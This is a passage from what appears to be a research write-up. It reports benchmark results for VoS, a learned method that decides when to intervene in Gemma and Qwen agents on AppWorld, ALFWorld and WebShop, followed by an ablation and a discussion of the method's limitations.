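| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

VoS improved every average, though by only about a point for Qwen on AppWorld. Intervening in every run there would have lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points. In ALFWorld, intervening in every live run raised Qwen's score from 52.5% to 69.0%, and being selective added only about two points more. The benefit of choosing carefully when to intervene therefore depends on how much harm the intervention does.

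The most direct support for learning from outcomes comes from comparing versions of VoS trained to predict different things. With Gemma on AppWorld, a version trained to predict failure scored 69.3% after rollback, hardly better than the unaided agent's 69.0%, while the version trained on measured outcomes scored 73.4%. The difference was smaller in live use, where the failure-trained version scored 72.5% and the outcome-trained version 73.6%.

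VoS needs access to the agent's word probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. Its training requires an environment that developers can reset, as Caddie's does, and takes thousands of repeated runs for each combination of agent, task and intervention. The version that works after the run also has to undo completed steps, which it can't do for irreversible ones such as buying a non-refundable ticket.
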